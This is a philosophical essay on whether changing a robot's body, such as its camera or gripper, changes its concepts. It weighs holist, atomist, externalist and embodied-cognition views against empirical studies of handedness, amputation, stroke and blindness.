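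Many holists, including Gilbert Harman and at one time Block, have replaced sameness of meaning with degrees of similarity. On their view, no two people mean exactly the same by "cat", but they mean something close. Fodor and Lepore replied that similarity presupposes the sameness it is supposed to replace. My concept of a cat resembles yours, presumably, because we both believe that cats are mammals. But we share that belief only if we mean the same by "mammal", which holists deny.

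The objection applies to the previous section's comparison of Garfield before and after the camera was added. That calculation counted the link to "lazy" as present both times. But with a camera, "lazy" may itself have gained links to pictures of sprawling animals, which makes it unclear whether the link is still the same. Within one NARS system, we can treat it as the same link because it still leads to the concept labeled "lazy". Labels can't be used this way to compare two systems, because one robot may store its concept of handles under the string that another uses for hinges.

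Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, made this objection to Paul Churchland, who treated concepts as positions in a space whose dimensions are properties, so that nearby positions are similar concepts. Suppose two people agree about Nebraska, except that one also has a view about how far it is from Guadalajara, a city the other has never heard of. One person's space then has a dimension that the other's lacks, and the theory doesn't define how similar their concepts are. Comparing only the shared dimensions can also mislead. Two people might agree on how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, while one also believes that rocks are more alive than turtles. Their agreement on the three shared dimensions wouldn't make their concepts of a rock similar.

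Replacing a robot's camera with a touch sensor removes colour and gloss from the space in which the robot represents objects and adds temperature and texture. Only properties such as shape and size remain to compare. Churchland relied on a method of comparing neural networks that have different numbers of units. Fodor and Lepore answered that this method compares the networks' internal states, and that a further argument is needed to show that similar states have similar contents.

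They also doubted that similarity would be useful even if someone could define it. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is still in a coma. Imitation diamonds are similar to diamonds, but someone who wants diamonds may have no interest in imitations.

These examples show less than Fodor and Lepore wanted. To predict that the robot will pull a handle, we need its goal and its belief to involve the same concept of a handle, but only in one robot at one time. A holist can grant that, because the concept has all the same links in both. The holist needs similarity only to compare concepts between systems or across time. The Nixon example does refute a theory on which reference, too, is a matter of degree, but Fodor and Lepore acknowledge in a note that the proposals they know of either keep the ordinary notion of reference or don't discuss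 reference.

Keeping reference also allows a reply to the question about cats and mammals. Two people's beliefs match if the beliefs are about the same things, so we can count how many of their beliefs about cats match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a way for two-factor theories to support the appeal to similarity. It seems to be the best answer available, but anyone who gives it has to accept Fodor and Lepore's main point, since similarity of role now depends on sameness of reference. The problem of the missing dimensions also remains, because someone has to decide how much colour matters to the concept of a handle compared with grasping, and none of these theories gives a rule for it.

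### Three changes to one robot

The rules lead to different answers for different devices. In each case, the robot has just been changed and has not yet learned anything new. Its concept of a handle has ten links, using invented numbers: four to image patterns, three to grasping and pulling, and three to other concepts such as "drawer". In the last case, the engineer removes both the camera and the gripper, and the program keeps running with its memory intact.

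| Rule | Suction pad replaces gripper | Touch sensor replaces camera | Both devices removed, memory kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holism, counting links that still work | Different: seeing a handle no longer leads to a successful pull | Different: no image can lead to "handle" | Different: no link to perception or action works |
| Holism, counting stored links (Wang's 2004 definition) | Same, until failed pulls change the numbers | Same, until the robot learns how handles feel | Same, apart from what the program forgets or infers |
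| Molecularism | Same if a handle is "a part for holding things by"; different if it is "what I can grasp and pull" | Same, unless the definition includes how handles look | Same if the definition mentions neither looks nor the robot's own actions |
| Informational atomism | Same: the camera still picks out handles | Lost, until touch comes to trigger the concept | Lost, unless it counts that handles would trigger it after reconnection |
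| Externalism, with reference fixed by history | Same: the robot learned the concept from handles | Same, for the same reason | Same, for the same reason |
| Two-factor theory, with reference fixed by history | Same reference, partly different role | Same reference, partly different role | Same reference; only the role in reasoning survives |
| Degrees of similarity, by working links | 7 of 10 links survive | 6 of 10 survive | 3 of 10 survive |

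Lewis's rule that most of the links are enough would turn the last row into "same", "same" and "different".

Informational atomism is the view most opposed to Wang's, and the only one in the table on which the gripper is irrelevant and the camera essential. An atomist can avoid making the camera essential by saying that a concept tracks whatever *would* trigger it under suitable conditions, since people don't lose the concept of a handle in the dark. But a robot with a capped lens only needs the cap removed, while a robot whose camera is gone needs a new camera, and one with a touch sensor may need weeks of training. If training counts as a suitable condition, an untrained robot would have the concept too. And if a robot without a camera has a keyboard, and honest users type "there is a handle in front of you" when there is one, its concept tracks handles again because the users see them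 and report them.

Taken literally, Wang's definition implies the least conceptual change of any link-counting rule when the robot loses both devices. As with the gripper, the 2009 clause about possible operations changes this result only if the engineer also deletes the commands.

### What "more or less" concedes

Holism about working links supports Wang's claim for any change that affects what the robot can sense or do, even on the strong reading that the robot ends up with a different concept. But by that standard, nobody's concepts would stay the same for long. If externalism is right, the claim is false of a concept's reference, although the robot will still think and act differently. If atomism is right, the claim is false for changes to effectors and partly true for changes to sensors. For molecularists, the answer depends on how the concept is defined. Two-factor theorists accept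 the claim for a concept's role and reject it for its reference.

Wang's wording best fits the view that concepts in different systems are similar by degrees. Wang writes that pictures and touch would bring the meaning of "Garfield" in NARS "closer" to its meaning in a typical human mind, and that people can use "the same concept with different meanings". The second phrase makes sense only if something other than meaning, such as the label, makes it the same concept. In the same paper he agrees with critics of AI that a computer without a human body can't form the same concepts as a human. These remarks are consistent if systems with different bodies never have exactly the same concepts, only more or less similar ones. So saying "more or less" does amount to conceding the similarity view, and the weak reading with it.

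Wang must then tell Fodor and Lepore which respects count and how much. He also no longer has a simple way to argue for the strong claim, because similarity, unlike sameness, isn't transitive. Suppose an engineer upgrades the robot ten times, and each upgrade replaces a different one of the ten original links. Each version shares nine links with the one before it, but the last shares none with the first. A historical externalist would say that the robot has had one concept of a handle all along. On the similarity view, its concept changed a little each time and completely over the series, and there need not be any single upgrade at which a new concept replaced the old one.

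## Whether the body causes thought or is part of it

A philosopher who compares concepts by degrees can say how much the robot's concept of a handle changed after the engineer replaced its hand, but not whether it had to change. That depends on what the old hand contributed. It may only have supplied experiences, which another device could in principle have supplied instead. Or grasping may have been part of this robot's thinking about handles, in which case no robot without a gripper could have quite the same thought.

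### Causes and parts

Thought depends causally on the body if the body merely brings thoughts about. It depends constitutively on the body if the body, or what the body does, is part of what those thoughts are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* illustrates the difference with a scone. Baking powder and a hot oven both make a scone rise, but only the baking powder is in the scone. For traditional cognitive scientists, the body is like the oven, because it stimulates the brain and the brain does the thinking. Many embodiment theorists think it is more like the baking powder. ("Body" in this debate leaves out the brain, as it would leave out a robot's host hardware.)

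Clark (2008) reports in *Pressing the Flesh* that Block accuses theorists of embodied cognition of a "causal/constitutive error". Block suspects that they have often shown only that the body affects a mental process, and then concluded that it is part of the process. The philosophers Adams and Aizawa make a similar charge, pointing out that a bowling ball's spin interacts with the surface of the lane but doesn't extend into it. Defenders answer that they don't rely on just any causal link. When someone works out a paragraph by writing it, only the marks on the paper have a claim to be part of the process, because they guide the next thought while the scratching of the pencil contributes nothing.

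Clark adds that "part" can mean two things. An arm may belong to the machinery that happens to carry out a mental process, as a particular chip belongs to a computer. Or a feature of the body may be so closely tied to a mental state that nobody could coherently imagine the state without it. The distinction matters for a body swap because parts can have substitutes. A baker who runs out of baking powder can still make scones with bicarbonate of soda and buttermilk.

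| The body's relation to a thought | When an engineer changes the body | Could a different body support the same thought? |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the thought | Nothing changes until new experience arrives | Yes, if it supplies the same input |
| It belongs to the machinery that carries out the thought | The process fails until something else does the missing part's job | Yes, if something else can do that job |
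| It is inseparable from the thought | The thought changes or ends at once | No |

Wang's conclusion doesn't depend on the bottom row, because by his theory a new hand that only causes new experience will still change the robot's mind in time. If the bottom row were also true, the change would be immediate and no engineer could prevent it.

### Seeing depth with a moving head

The philosopher Larry Shapiro has argued against body neutrality, the thesis that the properties of a body make no difference to the kind of mind it has. He also rejects the separability thesis, that a humanlike mind could exist in a body very unlike a human's. Both theses are natural for anyone who thinks of the mind as a program that could run on many machines.

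Shapiro's main example is depth perception. When people move their heads, nearby objects appear to move against those further away, which shows how far away things are. *The Embodied Cognition Research Programme* (Shapiro, 2007) describes the view that the head movements are themselves a kind of visual processing. Hearing is also generally more acute when the ears are further apart, and the auditory system can use that distance without representing it, just as a spring scale doesn't have to represent how far its spring is compressed. Shapiro's book *The Mind Incarnate* (2004) concluded that human vision needs a human body.

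Some arithmetic with a robot's camera helps to show how much of this follows. If the camera moves sideways by a distance b, the image of an object at distance Z shifts by

d = f·b/Z

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With f = 500 and a movement of 6 cm, a handle half a metre away shifts by 60 pixels and a wall two metres away by only 15. The robot works out distance by turning the formula round: Z = f·b/d.

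Suppose an engineer replaces the moving camera with two fixed ones, 12 cm apart. The same formula gives the shift between their images, which is now 120 pixels for the handle. A program that still assumes 6 cm will calculate that the handle is 25 cm away, and the gripper will close before reaching it. So Shapiro is right that a procedure for perceiving depth can work with one body and fail with another. But the engineer can correct the error by changing one number in the program, from 6 to 12, and the robot will then judge the handle's distance correctly without moving its cameras.

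Clark imagines an animal of the opposite design, FLICKER, whose single eye moves very rapidly from side to side of its face. With the right changes to its later neural processing, FLICKER could perceive depth using the same basic procedure as people with two eyes. Clark's argument here doesn't rule out that depth might feel different to FLICKER. Shapiro's examples show that human brains rely on human bodies, and that movement can do work one might have expected the brain to do, but they don't show that only a human body could support the same perception. Shapiro lists as unanswered the related objection that a traditional theorist could treat facts about the head as information the brain uses in its calculations.

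### Knowing what a movement will do

O'Regan and Noë (2001), in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, tie perception more closely to the body. They argue that seeing is a way of exploring the world that draws on knowledge of sensorimotor contingencies, the rules governing how sensory input changes with movement. To explain these rules, they imagine engineers steering an underwater vessel around the wreck of the *Titanic* after a sea monster has mixed up the cables. The lights on the control panel no longer make sense, but the engineers can press buttons and watch which lights change to work out which belong to the cameras and which to the robot arms.

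On this theory, the senses differ because each has its own rules for how movement changes its input. The image on the retina shifts when the eyes turn, expands when the body moves forward and goes blank during a blink. Blinking doesn't affect hearing, but turning the head changes the delay between a sound reaching one ear and the other.

Some of the rules depend on the sense organ. If you look at the middle of a long horizontal line and then at a point above it, the line's image on your curved retina changes shape. A camera with a flat sensor would follow a different rule. Other rules depend only on the object. If your eye moves along the line, the image stays the same, because every stretch of a straight line is like every other. This would be true even if your retina were corrugated. A robot with a new lens would therefore have to learn how the lens distorts things, but it could keep using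 the rule that identifies the straight edge of a drawer.

In a later book, Noë concluded that "to perceive like us", a creature must have a body like ours. Clark and Josefa Toribio had already objected to this kind of "sensorimotor chauvinism" in a commentary published with the 2001 paper. They asked whether anything would look different to a creature whose eyes jumped from point to point slightly faster than ours. O'Regan and Noë replied that the answer depends on how finely one compares. Described coarsely, what a user experiences through a device that converts camera images into touch is a kind of vision. But they insisted that bodily differences which alter the contingencies must make some difference to experience. They gave little reason to accept this for very small differences. People cannot tell some physically different colours apart, and small differences in contingencies might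 go unnoticed in the same way.

It is also doubtful that the theory makes the body itself part of perception. Block objected that someone could program a laptop with the few contingencies available to a person who is paralysed and nearly blind, and that the laptop still wouldn't see anything. O'Regan and Noë answered that perception requires practical mastery of the contingencies, which the laptop would lack. People who have just put on reversing goggles face the same contingencies as people who have adapted to the goggles, but see differently. O'Regan and Noë also accept that brain activity is enough to produce dreams, and that paralysed people can see if they once had some control over their visual input.

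These concessions suggest that knowledge of how a body works is part of perception, while the body itself may only have caused that knowledge. O'Regan and Noë would resist this, because they also say that skilful activity is the experience, but that is hard to reconcile with dreaming while lying still. The difference matters for robots because a robot given a new camera keeps everything it knew about how the picture changes with movement, although much of that knowledge is now wrong. Swapping only the gripper would leave most of its visual knowledge correct, since turning the camera would shift the picture as before.

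### Front and back for a floating sphere

Perceiving a handle is different from having the concept of one, and Wang's claim is about concepts. The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson also make an argument about concepts. They argue that people understand unfamiliar things through metaphors, as when an adult explains an election to a child as a race. They trace the starting points of these metaphors to the experience of moving a human body. For example, people form the concept "up" because they stand upright, and then use it to think about happiness, as in "my spirits rose".

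Creatures with very different bodies would lack these starting points. Lakoff and Johnson argue that if all the beings on a planet were "uniform stationary spheres floating in some medium" and perceived equally in all directions, those beings would have no concepts of front and back. A sphere that had never experienced gravity would also have no concept of up, so they think its concept of happiness would differ from ours.

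The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the example of spherical beings entirely speculative, since there are no such beings to test. People whose bodies differ provide better evidence. The example also changes several things at once, because the spheres have no faces, never move, and have no neighbours with a front and a back to observe. A sphere with a motor would have things ahead that it was about to hit and things behind that it had passed, which might be enough to give it the concepts of front and back without any change of shape. Engineers already build round robots that can roll in any direction and scan their whole surroundings. Their software often still has a "forward" axis because a programmer needed to choose one, although Lakoff and Johnson could reply that the programmer got the idea from having a human body.

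Even if the spheres would never form the concept of front, someone who already had it need not lose it by becoming a sphere. Johnson's summary in *embodied mind embodied meaning embodied thought* (The Philosophers' Magazine) is that what and how we think "are shaped by the nature of our bodies and brains", but a cause can shape something without being part of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* (2011) notes that even Descartes, who held that mind and body are distinct, recognised that thought depends partly on the body. Embodiment theorists therefore need to argue for a kind of dependence that Descartes would have denied.

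The extension to happiness is weaker still. Clark notices a tension in saying that other creatures would use different metaphors for happiness and so mean something different by it. If the metaphors are all for happiness, the creatures seem to share the concept. They could instead differ in their conception of happiness, in Shea's sense of the information a thinker stores with a concept.

### Ada, Adder and Odder

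Clark agrees with embodiment theorists that bodily movements can take part in thinking, but he denies that this ties a mind to one type of body. His position, extended functionalism, builds on functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, not by what it is made of. Clark applies this view to systems that include the body and objects around it. Functionalists often compare minds to software, which can run on different machines. The AI researcher Michael Timothy Bennett rejects this comparison because what software does depends on the hardware that interprets it.

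One of Clark's examples is an experiment by Ballard and colleagues, in which people used a mouse to copy a pattern of coloured blocks on a screen while the experimenters tracked their eyes. They looked back at the pattern very often, both before and after picking up a block, as if each look supplied only a colour or only a position. When a program changed a block's colour while they were looking elsewhere, they mostly didn't notice. They seemed to use the screen as a memory and eye movements to read from it.

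Clark then imagines three accountants. Ada is human and works quickly through long tables of figures, writing down intermediate results and looking back at them when she needs them. For example, to add 48, 75 and 39, she might write down 123, then look back at it before adding 39.

Adder is a snake-like creature that lies on a kind of touch screen. Its wriggles make symbols appear elsewhere on the screen, and it reads them by touch, much like Braille. It would produce the 123 by wriggling and feel for it later. Adder follows the same procedure as Ada, with the same division of work between brain and surroundings.

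Odder performs internally some of the operations that Ada and Adder perform through action and perception, so it might just remember the 123.

Clark's view is that all three could have the same mental states as far as accounting is concerned. Functionalists don't usually care exactly where in the brain an operation takes place, and he sees no more reason to care whether it takes place inside or outside the skin. He therefore rejects an inference that he finds in Shapiro:

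1. Bodily structures and movements can be key participants in information processing.
2. So two creatures can be in the same mental state only if they have the same bodily structures and make the same movements.

Ada's hand is part of her accounting, but Adder does the same accounts without a hand. So in this example, statement 1 is true and statement 2 is false. If anything, statement 1 makes it easier for different bodies to support the same mind, because each operation can happen in more places.

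This is a good reply to the inference, but it shows less about whole minds. Clark stipulates that the three follow the same procedure, and he compares them only as accountants. If someone spills coffee on the pad, Ada loses the 123 and Odder doesn't. Ada also knows how a pencil feels, which Adder has no reason to know. Anyone who counts such differences will say that their minds are only similar, so we still have to decide which similarities matter.

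Shapiro objects that a functionalist defence fits poorly with the main theme of embodied cognition. In the later article *Flesh matters* (2019), he separates two ideas that often go together: that the body is a computational resource within a larger system, and that it constrains cognition, so that creatures with different bodies think differently. He finds the second idea more interesting and argues that the body can be significant without being part of cognition. That seems right, so Block's charge does little to weaken Wang's argument, which requires the body to constrain what a system learns and does, not to be part of its thoughts.

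### Compensating for a new body

Clark's position depends on the idea that a bodily difference need not make a mental difference if later processing compensates for it, as it did when the engineer changed 6 cm to 12 cm in the depth program. In another of his examples, an assembly robot with flexible rubber mountings on its arms can fit small parts together with only rough visual guidance, because the rubber gives and the parts slide into place. A robot with rigid mountings does best by looking and correcting repeatedly. Both robots can do the job, but the rigid one has to compute adjustments that the rubber makes mechanically.

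Dempsey and Shani, in *Three misconceptions concerning strong embodiment*, reply that this kind of duplication works only by changing the second creature's physical make-up until it matches the first's. They accept that creatures with different bodies might have similar meanings if enough of their actions achieve the same ends, but deny that the meanings would be identical. Their reply works against anyone who thinks physical details are irrelevant. But Clark needs only the weaker claim that different combinations of body and processing can give the same result, and changing a number in a program does not make two fixed cameras any more like one moving camera.

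Still, compensation isn't automatic. The engineer who fitted the suction pad left the robot's memory alone, so nothing in its later processing made up for the new hand. Clark's argument shows that the mind can stay the same when the body changes, but it gives no reason to expect this when only the body changes. Compensation can move a calculation from one place to another, but it can't supply input that the new sensors don't register, such as colour for a robot that has only touch.

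### Space, orientation and presence

Clark thinks that in a few cases mental content and readiness to act are probably inseparable. He asks readers to imagine creatures that experience the world upside down but whose movements always succeed. They can plan and make difficult climbs, and they are never surprised that their actions work. Clark doubts that anyone can really imagine this. Being ready to deal with the world seems to be part of seeing it the right way up.

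Hearing where a sound comes from is similar. According to the philosopher Pete Mandik, we can't imagine hearing a sound from a particular direction while having no idea how to turn, point or walk towards it. Rick Grush similarly claims that someone completely unable to nod, tap or wave in time with a pulsating siren might know that it was pulsating but wouldn't hear it that way. Clark adds the example of feeling present in a place. Research on remote-controlled equipment suggests that this feeling depends on being able to move one's sensors and act on what they reveal.

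Much of the support for these cases comes from what philosophers can or can't imagine, which is not strong evidence. Clark also admits that even if hearing a pulse always brings such skills with it, a further step is needed to conclude that hearing a pulse is the same thing as having them.

Even if Clark is right about all these cases, they require very little of the body. Hearing a sound as coming from the left depends on a disposition to act, so a paralysed person can still do it. Clark finds no case in which the same mental state requires the same overall body. Adder can turn towards a sound as well as Ada can, and so can the robot, whichever hand it has. But the cases do suggest that a program that has never controlled any movement might reason correctly with the phrase "to my left" without ever perceiving anything as being on its left.

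### The enactive case in AI

The strong view of the body has recently returned in artificial intelligence. Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, draw on enactive theories, which, like O'Regan and Noë, treat perception as something an agent does. They hold that perception is impossible without a body, and they complain that AI researchers treat the body as an implementation detail. They are more sympathetic to reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, observes the results and learns from rewards.

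One of Rafiee and Sutton's examples is a system that has learned from video how traffic lights behave. It can predict that red will follow yellow, but if the light breaks, it can't work out what to do, because it has learned how the sequence usually continues and not how anyone could change it. This is a reasonable argument that a system that only observes will miss something. But it compares a system that can act with one that can't, so it doesn't show that two systems that can act must have similar bodies to perceive or think alike. Rafiee and Sutton also cite robotics work in which changing a robot's form changed what it could perceive, but we would also expect that result if the body were only a cause of thought and not part of it.

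Reinforcement learning does offer a way to make sensorimotor contingencies measurable. An agent can learn to estimate

P(next input | recent inputs, action)

which is the probability of each possible next input, given what it has just sensed and what it does. An experimenter could compare these probabilities before and after a change of body. With the suction pad in place of the gripper, the probabilities for turning the camera would hardly change, while those for closing on a handle and pulling would change a great deal. This would measure how much of the robot's practical knowledge had gone out of date, though not whether its concept of a handle was still the same.

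Rafiee and Sutton mention formal models of this general type, but they haven't yet turned the enactive ideas into tests. They leave open what a higher degree of "action–perception inseparability" would be, and whether a software agent with tools counts as embodied. Clark would probably say yes to the second question. He is inclined to define the body by its role, as whatever brings sensing and deliberate action together and gives a thinker access to outside resources. Such a body could be virtual, or spread over several places. On this definition, as on Wang's, a program's tools can be its body, and a programmer can replace them without changing the program.

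## Evidence from people whose bodies differ or change

People's bodies differ from birth, and strokes, amputations and even a thick glove can change what a body can do, though a person's hands or eyes can't be replaced as easily as a program's tools. Psychologists have tested knowledge of tools, actions and colours in people without hands or sight, and in people who lost the use of a hand as adults. If Wang is right, these people's concepts should differ from other people's, mostly for things they would have experienced through the missing hand or eye.

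### Good things on the dominant side

Handedness is a common, mild bodily difference. In 2009 the psychologist Daniel Casasanto proposed that people link "good" with the side of their dominant hand, because they act more easily on that side and tend to like what is easy. His participants read about Bob, a cartoon character who thinks pandas are good and zebras are bad (or the other way round). They saw Bob's head from above with an empty box on each side, and had to put the good animal in the box that best represented good things. They tended to choose the box on the side of their dominant hand.

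In *Where the ‘bad’ and the ‘good’ go*, Yamada, Xue and colleagues (2024) repeated this test with 2,222 people in 12 countries. Of the 2,068 right-handers, 61% put the good animal on the right, and of the 154 left-handers, 58% put it on the left. The odds of choosing the right-hand box were 2.18 times as high for right-handers as for left-handers (95% confidence interval 1.57 to 3.06). The effect is real but modest, since about four people in ten put the good animal on their non-dominant side. Yamada and colleagues saw no sign that culture determines the effect. But the share of right-handers who chose the right ranged from 44% in Iran to 77% in India, and some countries had only three or four left-handers for comparison. Another direct replication, *Goodness of the side of the dominant hand*, did not find the pattern in right-handers.

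Handedness lasts a lifetime, so it can't show whether a change of body changes the link. Casasanto and Chrysikou (2011), in *When Left Is “Right”*, tested people who had been right-handed before a stroke. Those with a disabled left hand still linked "good" with the right, while those with a disabled right hand linked it with the left. A stroke that disables the right hand usually damages the left half of the brain, and that damage could itself affect the answer. Another experiment in the paper avoids this problem by testing healthy right-handers after they had stood dominoes on end using both hands, with a bulky ski glove on one of them. Those who had worn the glove on the right hand tended to put the good animal on the left.

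De la Fuente, Casasanto and colleagues (2016), in *Motor Imagery Shapes Abstract Concepts*, repeated the glove experiment with 48 right-handers, who spent about eight and a half minutes on the dominoes. Of the 24 who wore the glove on the left hand, 16 put the good animal on the right. Of the 24 who wore it on the right hand, 4 did. (The paper gives an odds ratio of 2.5, but these counts give 10.) Another 48 people looked at the dominoes and gloves, closed their eyes and only imagined doing the task. Their answers split identically, 16 to 8 with the glove imagined on the left hand and 4 to 20 with it imagined on the right.

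The glove experiment therefore has one successful replication, but Casasanto is an author of both papers, and no independent laboratory appears to have published another. Yamada and colleagues replicated only the original test, not the glove experiment. The true effect could also be much smaller than reported, since each group had only 24 people. A few minutes in a glove moved the answers by 50 percentage points, while lifelong right-handers and left-handers in the 12 countries differed by only 19. *Can you handle this?* used a different task, in which people turned over cards with one hand and rated the pictures on them. Wearing a slippery glove on the dominant hand made no difference to the ratings.

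### A changed association or a changed concept

The glove changed which side participants associated with "good", but none of these experiments found that people came to consider different things good. Every participant had to understand "good" to place the good animal at all. The Max Planck Society therefore went too far when it announced in a press release, *When Left is 'Right'* (2011), that using the hands differently can change people's "judgements about the abstract ideas of goodness and badness".

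*When "good" is not always right* (Brouillet, Milhau and Brouillet, 2015) showed how easily the choice of side can change. Right-handers were given two toy animals to place on two small planks. When both planks lay flat on the table, 78% of 32 people put the good animal on the right. When the right plank would tip and drop whatever stood on it, 69% of another 32 put the good animal on the left. They didn't want the good animal to fall, and it would be strange to conclude that the unstable plank had changed their concept of goodness.

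The associations of a concept can form, weaken or disappear while a person still applies the concept to the same things and draws the same main conclusions from it. To show that the concept itself had changed, an experimenter would need to find people classifying or reasoning differently. Wang's definition doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of change. It treats a link to the left side like any other link, so the glove does change the meaning of "good" a little. This supports the weak reading of his claim, but not the strong one, which requires a different concept.

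The effect in people who only imagined wearing the glove is hard to explain if the body itself is responsible. Their hands were as free as before and they had no new experience of clumsiness, yet what they expected of their hands was enough to produce the effect. This fits the previous section's conclusion that knowledge of how a body works can matter more than the body.

Solana, Escámez and colleagues (2026), in *Action and abstraction*, tested whether movement affects how people interpret descriptions of actions. In eight experiments, 880 people moved their hands or feet rhythmically while they read about hand or foot actions and chose between a concrete and an abstract interpretation of each. For example, they could interpret "scoring a goal in soccer" as "kicking a ball" or "winning a match". According to the paper's subtitle, interfering with movement "changes meaning", but not all of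 the experiments gave significant results. Even where the interference had an effect, people were choosing between two interpretations that they understood equally well.

### Recognising actions without hands

Some neuroscientists have held that people recognise an action by mentally imitating it. The idea comes from the discovery of mirror neurons, brain cells in monkeys that fire both when the animal acts and when it watches another do the same. If imitation were the only way to recognise an action, people born without arms should have trouble recognising what other people do with theirs.

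Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023), in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, tested eight people born without upper limbs and 27 others of similar age. The participants watched clips of an actress miming 20 actions, such as playing the guitar. The clips grew longer until the participants could name the action, and both groups typically needed a little under a second. The data were six times more likely if the people without upper limbs were at least as good at this as the others than if they were worse.

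The researchers then showed an actor as 12 moving dots marking the main joints. Seven of the eight people without arms had working legs, so the researchers could compare how well those seven recognised arm actions, which they had never performed, and leg actions, which they had. They typically recognised 10 of 20 arm actions and 18 of 20 leg actions, compared with 14 and 17 in the comparison group. This difference between the groups was moderately large (η² = 0.20, meaning that it accounted for about a fifth of the relevant variation). People without arms recognised nearly all of the actions in ordinary video, so the actions themselves weren't the source of the difficulty.

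Vannuscorps and Caramazza suggest that people normally match what they see against movements they remember seeing. When the view is too poor for that, people with arms can silently copy the movement, which keeps it in mind for longer and may remind them of something they do themselves. People without arms can't do this, so although their concept of playing the violin seems intact, they have one fewer way to get from a few dots to that concept. The same researchers had earlier tested five of these eight people and concluded that vision alone was enough even with the dots, because two of the five did well. Adding three more participants changed that conclusion, which shows how much results in this field can depend on a few individuals.

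In *Motor control drives visual bodily judgements* (2020), Maimon-Mor, Schone and colleagues studied 17 people born with one hand, 16 who had lost a hand and 21 with two. Participants saw photographs of hands in simple and awkward postures and said as fast as possible whether each was a left or right hand. The people born with one hand made more errors on pictures of the hand they had than of the hand they lacked, a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations.

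It seems odd that people born with one hand did worse at identifying the hand they have. A low score can come from being unable to tell two things apart or from favouring one answer, and a statistical analysis can separate these causes. People born with one hand could tell left from right as well as anyone else but, when unsure, tended to name their missing hand. The researchers suggest that people with two hands compare the picture with both at once. People with one hand can compare it only with that one, and if it hasn't matched after a while, they answer that it must be the other. A computer simulation of this procedure reproduced the errors, although the researchers built it after seeing the results and adjusted its settings manually. If they are right, people born with one hand have the same concepts of left and right hands as other people but use a different procedure to apply them.

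### After losing a hand

The 16 amputees in that study performed much like people with two hands. Many amputees still feel the missing hand and can try to move it, though some of these phantom hands move more readily than others. Among the 15 amputees who could tap the fingers of their phantom hand, those who tapped faster also judged the photographs faster (a correlation of 0.70). The age at which they had lost the hand, and so how long they had used it, made little difference (0.17). Their speed at judging the photographs was therefore more closely related to the control they still had over the hand than to their past experience of using it.

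Brain scans support the idea that people can still control a hand after it has been amputated. In *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025) followed three adults who were scheduled to have an arm amputated. They scanned each person twice before the operation and several times afterwards, in one case up to five years later, and compared the three with 16 people who had both arms. In the scanner, the three moved their fingers one at a time, and after the operation they did the same with the phantom hand.

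Schone and colleagues found that neighbouring areas of the brain's map of the body did not take over the hand's area after the operation. Earlier research had suggested that they do so when a hand stops sending signals, especially the area for the lips. Six months after the operation, each finger's activity pattern still correlated with its pattern from before at between 0.68 and 0.91. A program trained on the earlier scans to distinguish the fingers could also distinguish them in the later ones, with 67% to 90% accuracy at each person's last scan. The fingers became slightly harder to tell apart in two of the three people, but the researchers attribute this largely to the long gaps between scans.

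These are maps of the body, not concepts, and the study had only three participants. But the result shows that something the brain learned with a hand can persist for years after the hand is gone. In this respect an amputee is like a robot whose engineer has removed the gripper but left "grasp" on its list of commands. Both can still issue the command, and Schone and colleagues think such outgoing signals may keep the brain's map in place. In people born without a hand, other parts of the body take over the brain area that would have served it. So it matters, for people as for the robot, whether they lost a part they had learned to use or never had it.

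### Knowing a hammer but not hammering

A stroke can damage a person's knowledge of how to use objects while leaving other knowledge intact. *Preserved Tool Knowledge in the Context of Impaired Action Knowledge* (Garcea, Dombovy and Mahon, 2013) describes a 47-year-old man, AA, whose stroke destroyed a large area on the left side of his brain and paralysed his right arm and leg. When he mimed using a tool with his left hand, he usually performed the right action but often held or moved his hand wrongly.

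| Task | AA | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Name tools in drawings | 87% | 92% |
| Name actions in photographs | 36% | 85% |
| Choose which of two objects has the same function as a third | 87% | 89% |
| Explain what a tool in his hand is for | 47% | 98% |
| Choose a tool's exact purpose, such as nailing or cutting | 47% | 93% |
| Choose how a tool moves, such as swinging or pulling | 60% | 93% |
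| Name a tool from a spoken definition | 17% | 92% |

Garcea and colleagues emphasise the first two rows. If people had to re-enact hammering to recognise a hammer, AA's loss of hammering should have left him unable to recognise hammers. When asked to name the action in a photograph of someone squirting, he said "spray bottle", and he kept naming objects even after several reminders.

The lower rows suggest that "preserved" overstates what AA kept. He could recognise and sort tools, but he couldn't reliably say what they were for, even when choosing from a list. The last row is weaker evidence about tools than it seems, because he also had trouble naming animals, furniture and musical instruments from their definitions. The stroke had also affected his speech, and the damage was too extensive for anyone to trace each failure to lost knowledge of movement. But he clearly kept the link from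 the look of a hammer to its name and lost many of the links from the hammer to its use. The robot with the suction pad is in a similar position with handles. A philosopher who thinks the concept of a hammer is whatever picks out hammers will say that AA still had it, while one who counts links will say that he had perhaps half of it.

### What blind people know about colour and size

We perceive most things through several senses, so someone who can't see a dog can still hear, smell and stroke it. Colour is a stricter test because only sight provides it. Ostarek and Bottini (2021) review what people blind from birth know about colour in *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*. When they rate how similar colours are, some give ratings that produce the same colour wheel as sighted people's. They also know that two lemons will probably have the same colour while two cars may not.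 Many know the usual colours of fruit and vegetables but are much less sure about animals.

*Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (Speed, Poort and colleagues, 2025) mentions two further differences between blind and sighted people. In a study by Kim and colleagues, both groups agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows. In a study by Connolly and colleagues, most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables, but they didn't use colour when sorting the foods into groups.

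The two groups seem to hold different beliefs about the same animal, the bear. A strict holist would have to say that they aren't really disagreeing, which is hard to believe because they could settle the question by measuring.

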